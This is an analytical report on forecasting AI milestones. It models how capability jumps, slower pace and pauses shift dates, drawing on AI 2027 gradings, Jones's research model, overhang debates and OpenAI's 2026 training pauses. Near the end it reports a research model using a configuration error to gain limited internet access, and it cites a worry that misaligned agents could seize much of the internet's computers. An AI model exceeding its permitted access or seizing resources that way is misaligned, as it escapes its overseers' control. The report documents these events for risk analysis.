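A forecaster may have only a rough idea of the level that matters. The AI Futures Project admits that it's unclear which time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would. Suppose the forecaster gives the threshold a 10% chance of being at most 16 times today's level, a 50% chance of being at most 64 times and a 90% chance of being at most 1,024 times. The date then has percentiles too:

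| Percentile of the date | No change | Fourfold jump | Double pace for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | month 16 | month 8 | month 8 |
| 50th | month 24 | month 16 | month 12 |
| 90th | month 40 | month 32 | month 20 |

The jump takes eight months off every percentile, so the 10th and 90th percentiles remain 24 months apart. Doubling the pace takes eight months off the 10th percentile and 20 off the 90th, which halves the gap. The jump saves less than eight months if the threshold is below level 4, because it passes the threshold at once and saves only the time that was left.

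Two people who disagree about the threshold should therefore react differently to news of a lasting speed-up. Someone who expected the milestone in month 40 should now expect it 20 months earlier, and someone who expected it in month 16 should expect it eight months earlier. After a jump, both should move their dates eight months earlier, so the gap between their dates stays the same.

### Running at 75% of a scenario's pace

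The difference between a lag and a slower pace matters for one of the best-known AI forecasts, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 3 April 2025). In its detailed scenario, AI companies fully automate coding and then build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, during 2027. The scenario contains many dated predictions that its authors can compare with events.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress on the measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A constant pace turns into a date as follows:

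forecast date = publication date + (scenario date − publication date) / pace.

The start of 2027 is 21 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 stretches this to about 32 months, which moves the date to December 2027. The end of 2027 is 33 months after publication, which becomes 51 months, or mid-2029. These dates match the period Lifland and Kokotajlo give for the move from automated coding to superintelligence, late 2027 to mid-2029. That stage also lengthens from 12 months to about 18.

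By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. At a pace of 75%, it expected an Automated Coder in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. Both dates fit a scenario that puts this milestone around December 2026, about 20 months after the scenario's publication. Dividing 20 months by 0.75 gives 27 months, and dividing by 0.6 gives 33.

At 75% of the pace, 16 months of real time cover 12 months of the scenario, so in August 2026 events were about four months behind. A reader could take this as a fixed delay or as a continuing slower pace:

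| | In the scenario | Four months late | At 75% of the pace throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | about December 2026 | April 2027 | June 2027 |
| Superintelligence | end of 2027 | April 2028 | December 2028 |

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an online post from about six months after the scenario's publication, described progress as roughly one month behind the scenario. If the lag stays at one month, an event the scenario places in January 2027 would come in February. If progress continues at five-sixths of the scenario's pace, the event would come in May. The difference between the two readings is larger for later milestones.

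Whether a delay will grow depends on why events fell behind the forecast. It will keep growing if each step takes longer than predicted, but it should stay fixed if the forecast started from the wrong level and growth since then has been as fast as predicted. The shortfall in uplift seems to come partly from a wrong starting level. The AI Futures Project says its estimate for late 2025 was about the level it had thought uplift had already reached in early 2025, because the scenario's starting figure was too high. The project concedes that it is less natural to describe this shortfall as a slower pace than it is for the other measures. If the mistake was entirely in the starting level, the formula overstates the delay to later milestones.

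The overall percentage also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions in the February grading were about computing power. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* averages by category to keep these from dominating, which gives 58% to 66%. A plain average of the 15 gives 75%, and their median is 84%. An event due at the start of 2027 would move to April 2028 at 58%, but only to May 2027 at 84%. The overall percentage also combines very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $20 billion was ahead of the predicted $18 billion, while the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, was 74.5% by mid-2025, below the predicted 85%.

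A constant pace is only an assumption. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in later years. Adjusting for this made their period later, from between late 2027 and mid-2029 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The grading is also one of several methods the group uses. Before the August estimate, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

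In the November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) started from METR's finding that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and estimated that AI itself contributed a 1.7-fold acceleration. They calculated that this put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. All the forecasters now think that a superhuman AI researcher, which would let a company replace its entire human research staff, will probably arrive in 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at only 50%.

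"Five months ahead" is a lead on one measure, so it doesn't replace the 75%, which averages many measures since April 2025. The real world took 19 months to reach a level on this measure that the scenario reaches after 24, which corresponds to an average pace of about 126% since publication. The closely related measure of research uplift had been well behind the others in August.

The size of the speed-up is very uncertain. METR's researchers would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. In the common example, a lasting change would save about five and a half months at the low end and 16 at the high end. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't easily narrow the range. Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of the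 new forecasts but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam objects to the choice of measure because OpenAI's real-work horizon has fallen further behind both the scenario and METR's trend.

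## When is a one-off gain worth less than it first appears?

In a steady-doubling model, growth depends only on the current level of capability, so a one-off gain brings the milestone forward by the number of months that gain would otherwise have taken. But some drivers of AI progress run on schedules that don't depend on capability, which makes the gain worth less. A better training method doesn't make a chip factory open sooner, and AI companies may keep hiring at the rate they had already planned.

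A one-off gain can lose value in two ways. AI improves through more computing power as well as better algorithms, so a gain in algorithms alone moves only part of the process forward. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so growth can slow after the gain.

### A year of algorithms without a year of chips

Effective compute combines the two main inputs to AI training:

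effective compute = computing power × algorithmic efficiency.

Algorithmic efficiency doubles when a company can train an equally good model with half the computing power. With the same computing power as before, the company can then train a model that would previously have needed twice as much.

A 2024 report by Epoch AI's Sevilla and Roldán found that the computing power used to train leading models grows by a factor of four to five a year (cited in Tadepalli, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, 2026). For algorithms, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses a doubling time of about 4.5 months, or a little over sixfold growth a year. That figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which describes its estimates as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent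 with them.

If computing power grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency sixfold, effective compute grows 30-fold. Suppose researchers find a whole year's worth of algorithmic improvements today. Effective compute rises sixfold at once, a rise that would ordinarily have taken

ln 6 / ln 30 = 0.53 years.

If a company's algorithms jump a year ahead, the milestone comes only about six months sooner, because the company still has to run them on today's chips. In the common example, capability roughly triples and the milestone moves from month 24 to about month 18. This assumes that capability depends only on effective compute, whether it comes from algorithms or chips.

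### DeepSeek and the shifting curve

*On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, gives a sense of how large such gains usually are. Amodei was responding to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had come close to the performance of leading American models on some tasks at a much lower training cost.

Amodei describes algorithmic progress as "shifting the curve" that links training cost to performance. For example, an improvement that doubles efficiency lets a company reach a given score for $5 million instead of $10 million. He argues that companies rarely keep the savings, because a smarter model is worth so much to them that they spend as much as before, or more, to train a better one. He says every leading AI company regularly finds efficiency improvements of about 1.2 times, sometimes of about 2 times, and occasionally of about 10 times.

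The table converts these improvements into months. The second column shows the mistake of counting them against algorithmic progress alone. The last column uses a slower growth rate from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, which estimates that effective training compute has recently grown about tenfold a year.

| Gain in efficiency | Against algorithms alone (6x a year) | Against effective compute (30x a year) | Against effective compute (10x a year) |
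|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 1.2 months | 20 days | 29 days |
| 2 times | 4.6 months | 2.4 months | 3.6 months |
| 6 times | 12 months | 6.3 months | 9.3 months |
| 10 times | 15.4 months | 8.1 months | 12 months |

Even these figures apply only to gains beyond the trend. Amodei guessed that algorithmic and hardware improvements together were cutting the cost of a given performance about fourfold a year. He also judged DeepSeek-V3 to be about a factor of two behind the American models of a year earlier. On those numbers, a training cost about eight times lower would have been on trend, and he thought DeepSeek had achieved at most that. A forecast that already included the trend therefore needed no change.

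Amodei had an interest in this conclusion because he was a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for export controls on chips. He also gave only a rough cost for Anthropic's own model, a few tens of millions of dollars, compared with DeepSeek's reported $6 million. His reasoning still explains why a large fall in cost can look like a jump when it is a year of ordinary progress, first seen at a different company.

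### How much of progress comes from algorithms?

The sixfold figure for algorithmic progress is very uncertain. Tadepalli pools four estimates whose growth rates differ by more than a factor of ten. The slowest is 9% a year, and the fastest is 3.2-fold a year, based on the falling price of running AI models that reach a fixed score on a science test. The pooled estimate is about 2.5-fold.

If computing power keeps growing fivefold a year, a year's algorithmic progress is worth 4.4 months at the pooled rate and less than three weeks at the slowest. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, whose work Tadepalli uses, directly estimate that algorithms account for 46% of the growth in METR's time horizon. At that share, a year's algorithmic progress is worth 5.5 months, which is between the values for the pooled and sixfold rates. Tadepalli's range for the share, 31% to 71%, gives about four to eight and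 a half months.

The slowest estimate comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old AI architectures with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only about a 2.6-fold gain was independent of the amount of computing power. The rest came from changes that help more as models get larger. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains with a lot of computing power but relatively small gains with little.

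Another reason to discount an early algorithm is that it has to run on smaller computers. If researchers find next year's methods today, they may not get the full sixfold gain until they have next year's larger computers.

### Jones's model: ideas get harder to find

Algorithms also follow a schedule of their own, because people have to discover them. The economist Charles Jones published a model of this process in 1995, and researchers now often apply it to AI:

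dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

Here A is the level of technology (capability, in the common example), and L is research effort, such as the number of researchers. The constant δ sets how productive researchers are, and the exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to double the speed of progress.

The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find. If research effort stays the same, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(−β), so doubling A halves the growth rate when β = 1 and lowers it by about a fifth when β = 0.3. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

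Technology can still double steadily if research effort keeps growing. In that case

β × growth rate of A = λ × growth rate of L.

On a chart, this steady path looks the same as the level-driven exponential of the earlier sections. They behave differently after a jump, because here L grows independently of capability.

### How the lead fades

To find out how much a jump saves, it helps to follow A^β instead of A. The chain rule gives

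d(A^β)/dt = β × A^(β−1) × dA/dt = β × δ × L^λ.

A has dropped out of the right-hand side. Each month's research therefore adds a fixed amount to A^β, however high capability already is.

Set today's level to 1. On the steady path with doubling time D, A^β equals 2^(βt/D) at time t, so research done between today and then has added 2^(βt/D) − 1. If capability jumps today to level k, the same research adds the same amount to a higher starting point:

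A^β = k^β + 2^(βt/D) − 1.

Capability reaches a milestone at M times the starting level when the right-hand side equals M^β. Solving for t gives (D/β) × log2(M^β − k^β + 1). Without the jump, the wait would have been (D/β) × log2(M^β), so the difference is

saving = (D/β) × log2[M^β / (M^β − k^β + 1)].

The next table applies this to a twofold jump when capability doubles every four months:

| Threshold | β close to 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 | β = 1 |
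|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times today's level | 4 months | 3.7 months | 3.2 months | 1.7 months |
| 16 times | 4 months | 3.2 months | 2.0 months | 11 days |
| 64 times | 4 months | 2.8 months | 1.3 months | 3 days |
| 1,024 times | 4 months | 2.1 months | 17 days | 4 hours |

When β is close to zero, the jump saves the full four months. At β = 0.3, it loses two-thirds of that saving by the milestone in the common example, and at β = 1 it loses almost all of it. The larger, fourfold jump, which saved eight months under level-driven growth, also saves less here, about three months at β = 0.3 and eight days at β = 1.

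The lead fades because the researchers would soon have found the same ideas anyway. For example, when β = 1, A counts the research done so far. Going from level 1 to level 64 takes 63 units of research, and a twofold jump today saves one of them. Researchers now need four months to produce that unit. By month 24, research effort has grown enough to produce about 11 units a month, so the saved unit brings level 64 forward by less than three days.

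Growth also slows after the jump. At β = 1, capability takes 6.3 months to go from level 2 to level 4, instead of the usual four. A climb no longer takes the same time whenever it starts, because capability has reached level 2 with a research workforce that is normally only large enough for level 1.

In this model, a lasting increase in research effort brings a milestone forward by much more than a one-off discovery does. If β = 0.3 and λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers at every future date brings the common milestone forward by 8.5 months, compared with 1.3 months for a twofold jump in capability. Growth still eventually returns to its old rate. The gain can't exceed 13.3 months, the time research effort takes to double in this case, however distant the milestone is.

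### Both discounts at once

The two discounts can apply to the same gain. Suppose the milestone is two years away and researchers find a year's worth of algorithmic improvements today, a sixfold gain. Computing power keeps growing fivefold a year, and algorithmic efficiency would have grown sixfold a year without the jump. β now describes how much harder it becomes to improve algorithmic efficiency.

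| Assumption | Milestone comes sooner by |
|---|---|
| Computing power also jumps a year ahead, and the lead doesn't fade | 12 months |
| Computing power keeps to its schedule | 6.3 months |
| Computing power keeps to its schedule, and β = 0.3 | 2.9 months |
| Computing power keeps to its schedule, and β = 1 | 15 days |

A forecaster who hears that a laboratory is "a year ahead" in algorithms could therefore be right to move the milestone date by six months or by only two weeks, depending mostly on β.

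### Estimates of diminishing returns

Researchers usually estimate a ratio called the returns to research, r = λ/β, rather than β alone. This ratio is the number of times technology doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. If r is 2, doubling that total makes software four times as efficient. Economists estimate r by comparing the growth of some measure of efficiency with the growth of research effort.

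Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports such estimates from Epoch AI for several fields of software. Tadepalli adds a new estimate for the efficiency of running AI models and lists others, including one by Erdil and colleagues for chess programs and two from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Where the sources give ranges, these are 90% or 95% intervals.

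| Field | Reported by | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running AI models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Computer vision | Forethought | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Chess programs | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Learning games from less data | Forethought | 1.6 | – |
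| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | Forethought | 3.5 | – |
| Linear programming | Forethought | 1.1 | – |

Most central estimates are above 1, but several intervals include values both above and below 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews the work of Erdil and colleagues and notes that, outside chess, the median estimates are above 1 but the difference from 1 isn't statistically significant.

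The data also has problems that better statistics can't fix. Ho and Whitfill measure the number of researchers by counting the people who have published papers in a field, which misses contributions from neighbouring fields. Most estimates use training efficiency and leave out later improvements to a trained model. Including these would raise r. Forethought thinks they could raise it by up to a factor of two, and new capabilities by another factor of two. Its best guess is between 1 and 4.

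Growing computing power may have inflated the estimates. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so some of the progress credited to people may have come from larger experiments. Forethought lowers its guess to between 0.5 and 2 if the supply of chips stays fixed. According to an automatically generated summary of Ho and Whitfill's essay, allowing for this bottleneck cuts the returns about threefold, to below 1. If software progress depends on experiments that need ever more chips, its timing will depend on when those chips arrive, and a lead in algorithms will be harder to keep.

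### From published estimates to months

An estimate of r alone doesn't determine how fast a lead fades, because the same ratio can come from very different values of β. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from Epoch AI, assumes r = 1.25 and λ = 0.4, which gives β = 0.32. Chan and colleagues average the central estimates from three fields of AI research and get an r of about 1.4, with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01.

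These two values of r are close, but in the common example a twofold jump would save 1.2 months with the first β and less than three days with the second. Neither value is well established. *GATE* treats its β as uncertain by about a factor of ten. Jones's model normally rules out a λ above 1, which would mean that researchers working at the same time help each other more than they duplicate each other's work.

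Forecasters can also estimate the fading from the growth of research staff. On the steady path, β times the growth rate of technology equals λ times the growth rate of research effort, so they can calculate β from the two growth rates and a guess at λ. Tadepalli reports that staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year at OpenAI and about 2.4-fold across AI laboratories. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year and λ is 1, this implies a β of about 0.5, and the year's worth of algorithms in the last example saves 1.8 months. If λ is 0.5, β is about 0.24 and the saving is 3.4 months.

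On this evidence, a β of 1 looks too pessimistic. If no effort is duplicated, a β of 1 would require research effort to grow as fast as algorithmic efficiency, sixfold a year, and staff numbers have grown much more slowly. But research effort may also include the computing power used for experiments, which has been growing faster than staff. Counting it would raise β and make the lead fade sooner. A reasonable central guess is therefore that a year's worth of algorithms saves two or three months, but the data doesn't exclude a few weeks or the full six months.

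### What would stop the lead from fading

The lead fades in Jones's model because the jump doesn't affect research effort. If higher capability leads to more research, the head start lasts longer. Better AI could bring in revenue that pays for more researchers and chips, or do some of the research itself. Jones's original paper made a similar argument about human history. In it, Ord explains, better technology allowed the population to grow, and the larger population then produced more ideas.

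Even modest feedback preserves more of the lead. If β = 0.3 and each doubling of capability raises the productive value of research effort, L^λ, by 15% above its schedule, the feedback offsets two-thirds of the growing difficulty, and the lead fades as if β were 0.1. In the common example, a twofold jump then saves 2.8 months instead of 1.3. If each doubling raised L^λ by 23%, the feedback would cancel the growing difficulty and the jump would save the full four months.

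The strongest version of this feedback is AI that does all the research. Ord describes a model in which research effort equals computing power times the efficiency of AI, L = C × A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β).

If computing power C stays constant, the right-hand side depends only on A, so growth is level-driven again. A head start measured in months then never shrinks, even if β is large.

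It is unclear how much extra research effort can speed up AI progress, since even an unlimited supply of AI researchers might have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research labour can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. According to Tadepalli, the estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution. If no substitution is possible, extra researchers would achieve little without extra chips, and the lead would fade much as it does in Jones's model.

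How long a head start lasts also depends on the kind of discovery behind it. Jones's equation treats a jump as if researchers had used up all the ideas that normally lie between the old level and the new one. A discovery that opens a new field may leave most of those ideas untouched. Amodei describes the reasoning models of 2024 and early 2025 in this way. Companies had begun to train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes. Spending $1 million instead of $100,000 on this stage still produced huge gains. If the older ideas also remain to be found after a jump, later progress is no harder than before and the head start can last.

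A forecaster can check whether the lead from a jump is fading by measuring the doubling time in the months that follow. If the doubling time is normally four months, a twofold jump that uses up ideas would at first lengthen it to about five months at β = 0.3 and to eight at β = 1. If capability keeps doubling every four months, the lead isn't fading. The difference between four and five months is small compared with the noise in most measures of AI capability, so this test works best after a large jump.

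## Does a pause delay the milestone by its own length?

A pause has the opposite effect of a jump. If everything that drives AI progress stops for six months and then resumes where it left off, capability reaches every later level six months late. In the common example, the milestone moves from month 24 to month 30. When progress resumes, capability is about 2.8 times lower than it would have been without the pause, the same factor by which a six-month shift forward would have raised it.

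A temporary slowdown has the opposite effect of a temporary burst. If progress runs at a fraction q of its old pace for w months, the milestone comes (1 − q) × w months late, so a year at half speed delays it as much as a six-month stop. If the slowdown is permanent, the remaining time R stretches to R/q, so more distant milestones are delayed more.

A complete stop would have to include chip factories, data-centre construction and hiring. Real pauses cover much less, and the work that continues can make up part of the lost time.

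### Chips that pile up during a pause

If computing power grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency sixfold, computing power supplies 47% of progress and algorithms supply 53%. Suppose all AI companies stop training and algorithmic research for six months but keep buying chips. In the common example, six months of ordinary progress is 1.5 doublings, about 0.7 from chips and about 0.8 from algorithms. By the end of the pause, the companies have bought enough chips to raise capability by a factor of 1.6 without better algorithms. Forecasters call this unused potential an overhang.

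Once the companies have trained a system on the extra chips, 5.3 doublings remain instead of six. These take about 21 months, so the milestone comes in month 27.2. The six-month pause has delayed it by 3.2 months, or 53% of the pause's length.

The delay depends on what stops:

| What stops for six months | What carries on | Delay after catching up |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Nothing | 6 months |
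| Training and algorithmic research | Chip purchases | 3.2 months |
| Growth in the stock of chips | Algorithmic research | 2.8 months |
| Large training runs only | Chip purchases and algorithmic research | None |

The last row is the most optimistic case for catching up, because it assumes researchers can keep improving algorithms without testing them in large training runs.

The 3.2-month delay in the second row applies if companies buy chips on schedule throughout the pause. If the stock of chips grows at half its usual rate, the delay is 4.6 months. If the stock doesn't grow at all and companies never make up the missing purchases, the delay is the full six months. Purchases might well fall, since a company with no better model to sell may struggle to raise money for data centres. But if chip makers kept producing and stored what they couldn't sell, companies could buy those chips later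 and catch up.

Catching up also takes time. A large training run lasts months and needs finished data centres with enough electricity. A milestone that would have come soon after the pause could therefore be delayed by nearly six months, even if one two years away is delayed by only three.

The loss in algorithms can also shrink. In Jones's model, where ideas get harder to find, a delay fades just as a head start does. If companies keep hiring researchers during the pause but the researchers discover nothing until it ends, the delay to a milestone two years away falls from 3.2 months to 1.2 months with β = 0.3, and to about four days with β = 1. If hiring also stops for six months, the delay stays at 3.2 months.

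### Does speeding up now leave less to gain later?

Overhang also matters when a gain arrives early. If capability will catch up with the available chips and money anyway, an early advance may use up progress that would otherwise have come later.

Paul Christiano made this argument about his own work. At OpenAI he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. He meant it as a step towards safer AI, but critics argued that it sped up the whole field by making chatbots more useful. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, replied that avoiding RLHF would have created an overhang, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and progress would have been faster and more abrupt once they noticed. He expects a similar effect if companies hold back on spending now, since they can then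 increase it faster later, from a lower starting point. He would rather the first transformative systems came from training runs costing $10 billion than $1 billion. In his view, these effects cancel most of the benefit of slowing down.

For the date of a milestone, the argument needs a ceiling on capability that rises on its own schedule. Suppose today's chips could support a level of 4, but companies have spent so little that capability is only at 1. The ceiling doubles every eight months as chip factories expand. Capability doubles every four months until it reaches the ceiling, and then grows no faster than the ceiling does. The table gives the month in which capability reaches each level:

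| | Level 8 | Level 16 | Level 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | month 12 | month 16 | month 32 |
| Twofold jump today | month 8 | month 16 | month 32 |
| Four-month pause today | month 16 | month 20 | month 32 |
| Twofold jump that also doubles the ceiling | month 8 | month 12 | month 24 |

The jump brings level 8 four months closer but doesn't change when level 64 arrives, because by then the supply of chips determines the rate of progress. The pause has no lasting effect for the same reason. Christiano's argument therefore holds only for milestones that come after companies have used up the overhang.

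Forecasters disagree about which of these describes transformative AI. Oliver Habryka's *AI Timelines* summarises a debate between Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and Ajeya Cotra of the foundation Open Philanthropy. At the time, companies could still scale up a lot by spending more on chips already available, but within a few years they would need the semiconductor industry to expand. Kokotajlo thought transformative AI was more likely to arrive before that point, and Cotra thought it was more likely to arrive after. An early advance would keep most of its head start if Kokotajlo is right, but lose much of it if Cotra is.

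A commenter on Christiano's essay asked whether it would be better to hold back and then agree not to rush later. An overhang speeds up progress only if companies are free to use it, which is another assumption. If a law limited growth after a pause, the delay could last.

Another commenter argued that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters, and that this is how most science and engineering has an effect. His answer is in slight tension with the overhang argument, because if an early start helps safety research, it could help capabilities too. The two are consistent if the supply of chips limits capabilities but not safety research. He also guesses that his work from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by only a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI only a few days closer.

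### Does a visible advance bring more than its own head start?

The opposing argument is that an impressive product attracts money and talent, which speed up progress further. Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the discussion of RLHF took place, made this case about OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. It was released in November 2022 and had about 100 million monthly users by January, according to a UBS estimate. Habryka thought that ChatGPT alone had the effect of roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He credited most of its success to RLHF. Christiano gave more weight to the convenient chat interface and to people not having noticed how good the underlying models had become.

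Habryka and Christiano's estimates were closer than their argument suggested, though neither had measured the effect. Habryka put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano guessed that an increase of that size would bring AGI one to two weeks closer, or less than a week if it lasted only one year. He guessed one to four weeks for the whole ChatGPT release. Habryka guessed eight to 16 weeks, mainly because he thought the extra money would go more directly into building AGI.

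Much of the difference depends on when the money would have arrived without ChatGPT. Christiano expected people to realise how capable AI had become by the release of GPT-4 at the latest, three and a half months after ChatGPT. If so, ChatGPT brought the investment forward by only that long. Progress that is 20% faster for three and a half months gains three weeks, which is within Christiano's range. To reach Habryka's range in the same period, progress would have had to be about 50% to 100% faster. Habryka's estimate is easier to believe if the extra investment lasted. Progress that was 10% faster would have taken about 18 to 37 months to build up that lead.

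The money also has to buy something that speeds up progress. If chip factories are already at full capacity, extra demand at first mostly raises prices. If that demand leads chip makers to build more factories, the ceiling rises. In the bottom row of the table above, a twofold jump that also doubles the ceiling brings level 64 eight months closer, twice the jump's own head start. The two arguments can therefore both be right about different advances, depending on whether an advance only uses up existing chips and money or also leads to more of them.

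Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that the effect on investment and competition is real. He argues that a leading company can persuade others to adopt safer practices, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Visible advances can also slow progress if they alarm people enough to bring in regulation. One of Habryka's critics raised this possibility in 2023, and by 2026 the heads of the leading companies were discussing how to slow down.

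### If computing power grows more slowly

So far, this report has treated chips and algorithms as separate sources of progress. They may be more closely linked, because researchers need chips for their experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) bases its forecast on this link, using Jones's equation for algorithmic progress but replacing the number of researchers with the computing power spent on experiments. In this model, the long-run growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is proportional to the growth rate of experimental computing power.

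Computing power therefore matters twice, once for training and once for finding better algorithms. If training and experiments keep constant shares of the total, METR's time horizon follows

growth rate of horizon = c × growth rate of computing power,

where c is a constant. Halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of the horizon. In the common example, this would stretch the wait from 24 months to 48. If algorithms kept improving at their own pace, the same slowdown would stretch it only to about 31 months.

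Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate c from OpenAI's record between 2018 and 2025, using its tax filings and Epoch AI's data to work out its computing power. For later years they use OpenAI's spending projections, in which computing power grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. Under these projections, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend implies. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

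The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the doublings they require happen after the slowdown begins. Suppose the doubling time in the common example rises from four months to eight in month 12. Capability still reaches level 8 on time, but it reaches level 64 a year late and level 1,024 more than two years late.

To test the assumption that c is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share algorithms but differ in computing power. If the theory is right, plotting horizon against computing power, both on logarithmic scales, should give a straight line with the same slope for each family. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, and 95% after they adjusted for how efficiently each model used its training budget. The line flattens slightly for the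 largest models, and allowing for this increases the delay to a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

When they also added human researchers to the equation, halving the growth of computing power cut the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, so leaving researchers out doesn't change the result much.

The forecast dates have held up less well. They start from METR's seven-month doubling time, but at the recent pace AI would reach a one-month horizon in mid-2027, before the projected slowdown begins. Progress also looks less closely tied to computing power than the model assumes, since KSL reports that METR has ruled out growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's recent acceleration. Whitfill and colleagues warned that their model would stop working if AI labour began to drive research. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR expected compute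 limits to slow the horizon's growth only somewhat, because companies would respond by investing more in algorithms.

In the model, if algorithmic progress depends on experiments, six months without growth in the stock of chips would eventually delay progress by the full six months, instead of 2.8. A pause in research alone would cause a much shorter delay, because researchers would return to a larger stock of chips and could make up most of the lost work.

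### What "an extra year or two" would take

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of serious failures, if companies used the time to make AI safer. Under his proposal, companies could keep training models but would take enough time to test and safeguard each one, and independent evaluators inside the companies would check that they did.

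This would slow the whole process, so the size of the cut depends on how far away the critical level is. To add x months to a wait of R months, progress has to run at R/(R + x) of its old pace:

| Wait at the present pace | Pace that adds one year | Pace that adds two years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 33% | 20% |
| 12 months | 50% | 33% |
| 24 months | 67% | 50% |

Amodei doesn't define the critical level, but he worries that within six to 12 months, a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be able to take over much of the internet's computers. Companies would have to cut the pace of progress by between half and two-thirds to delay that danger by a year.

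In 2023, an open letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Amodei also thinks that slowing down made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. A pause would have delayed both the first models worth studying and the dangerous ones, without adding time between them. A slowdown adds that time if it begins once models worth studying exist. Christiano takes a similar view, saying that most effective safety work will happen close to the point of danger.

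### What OpenAI and Anthropic have paused

OpenAI's pauses were much shorter. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller training runs continued. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that OpenAI said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", but it mainly stopped one stage of training. Even if all algorithmic progress at OpenAI had stopped for the two weeks, continued chip deliveries would have cut the eventual delay to about seven days.

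The official length of a pause can also understate the disruption. Help Net Security reports that many projects involving the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra stayed on hold until engineers had moved them to more secure systems. New monitoring added an estimated 20% to the cost of the model use it covered. If that increase applied to all of OpenAI's computing power, it would cause a one-time loss of about 20 days of progress.

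In the broader September pause, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of the models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Stopping internal use also slows researchers who rely on the models. Still, if chips arrived on schedule, even 11 days without any algorithmic progress would delay the milestone by only about six days.

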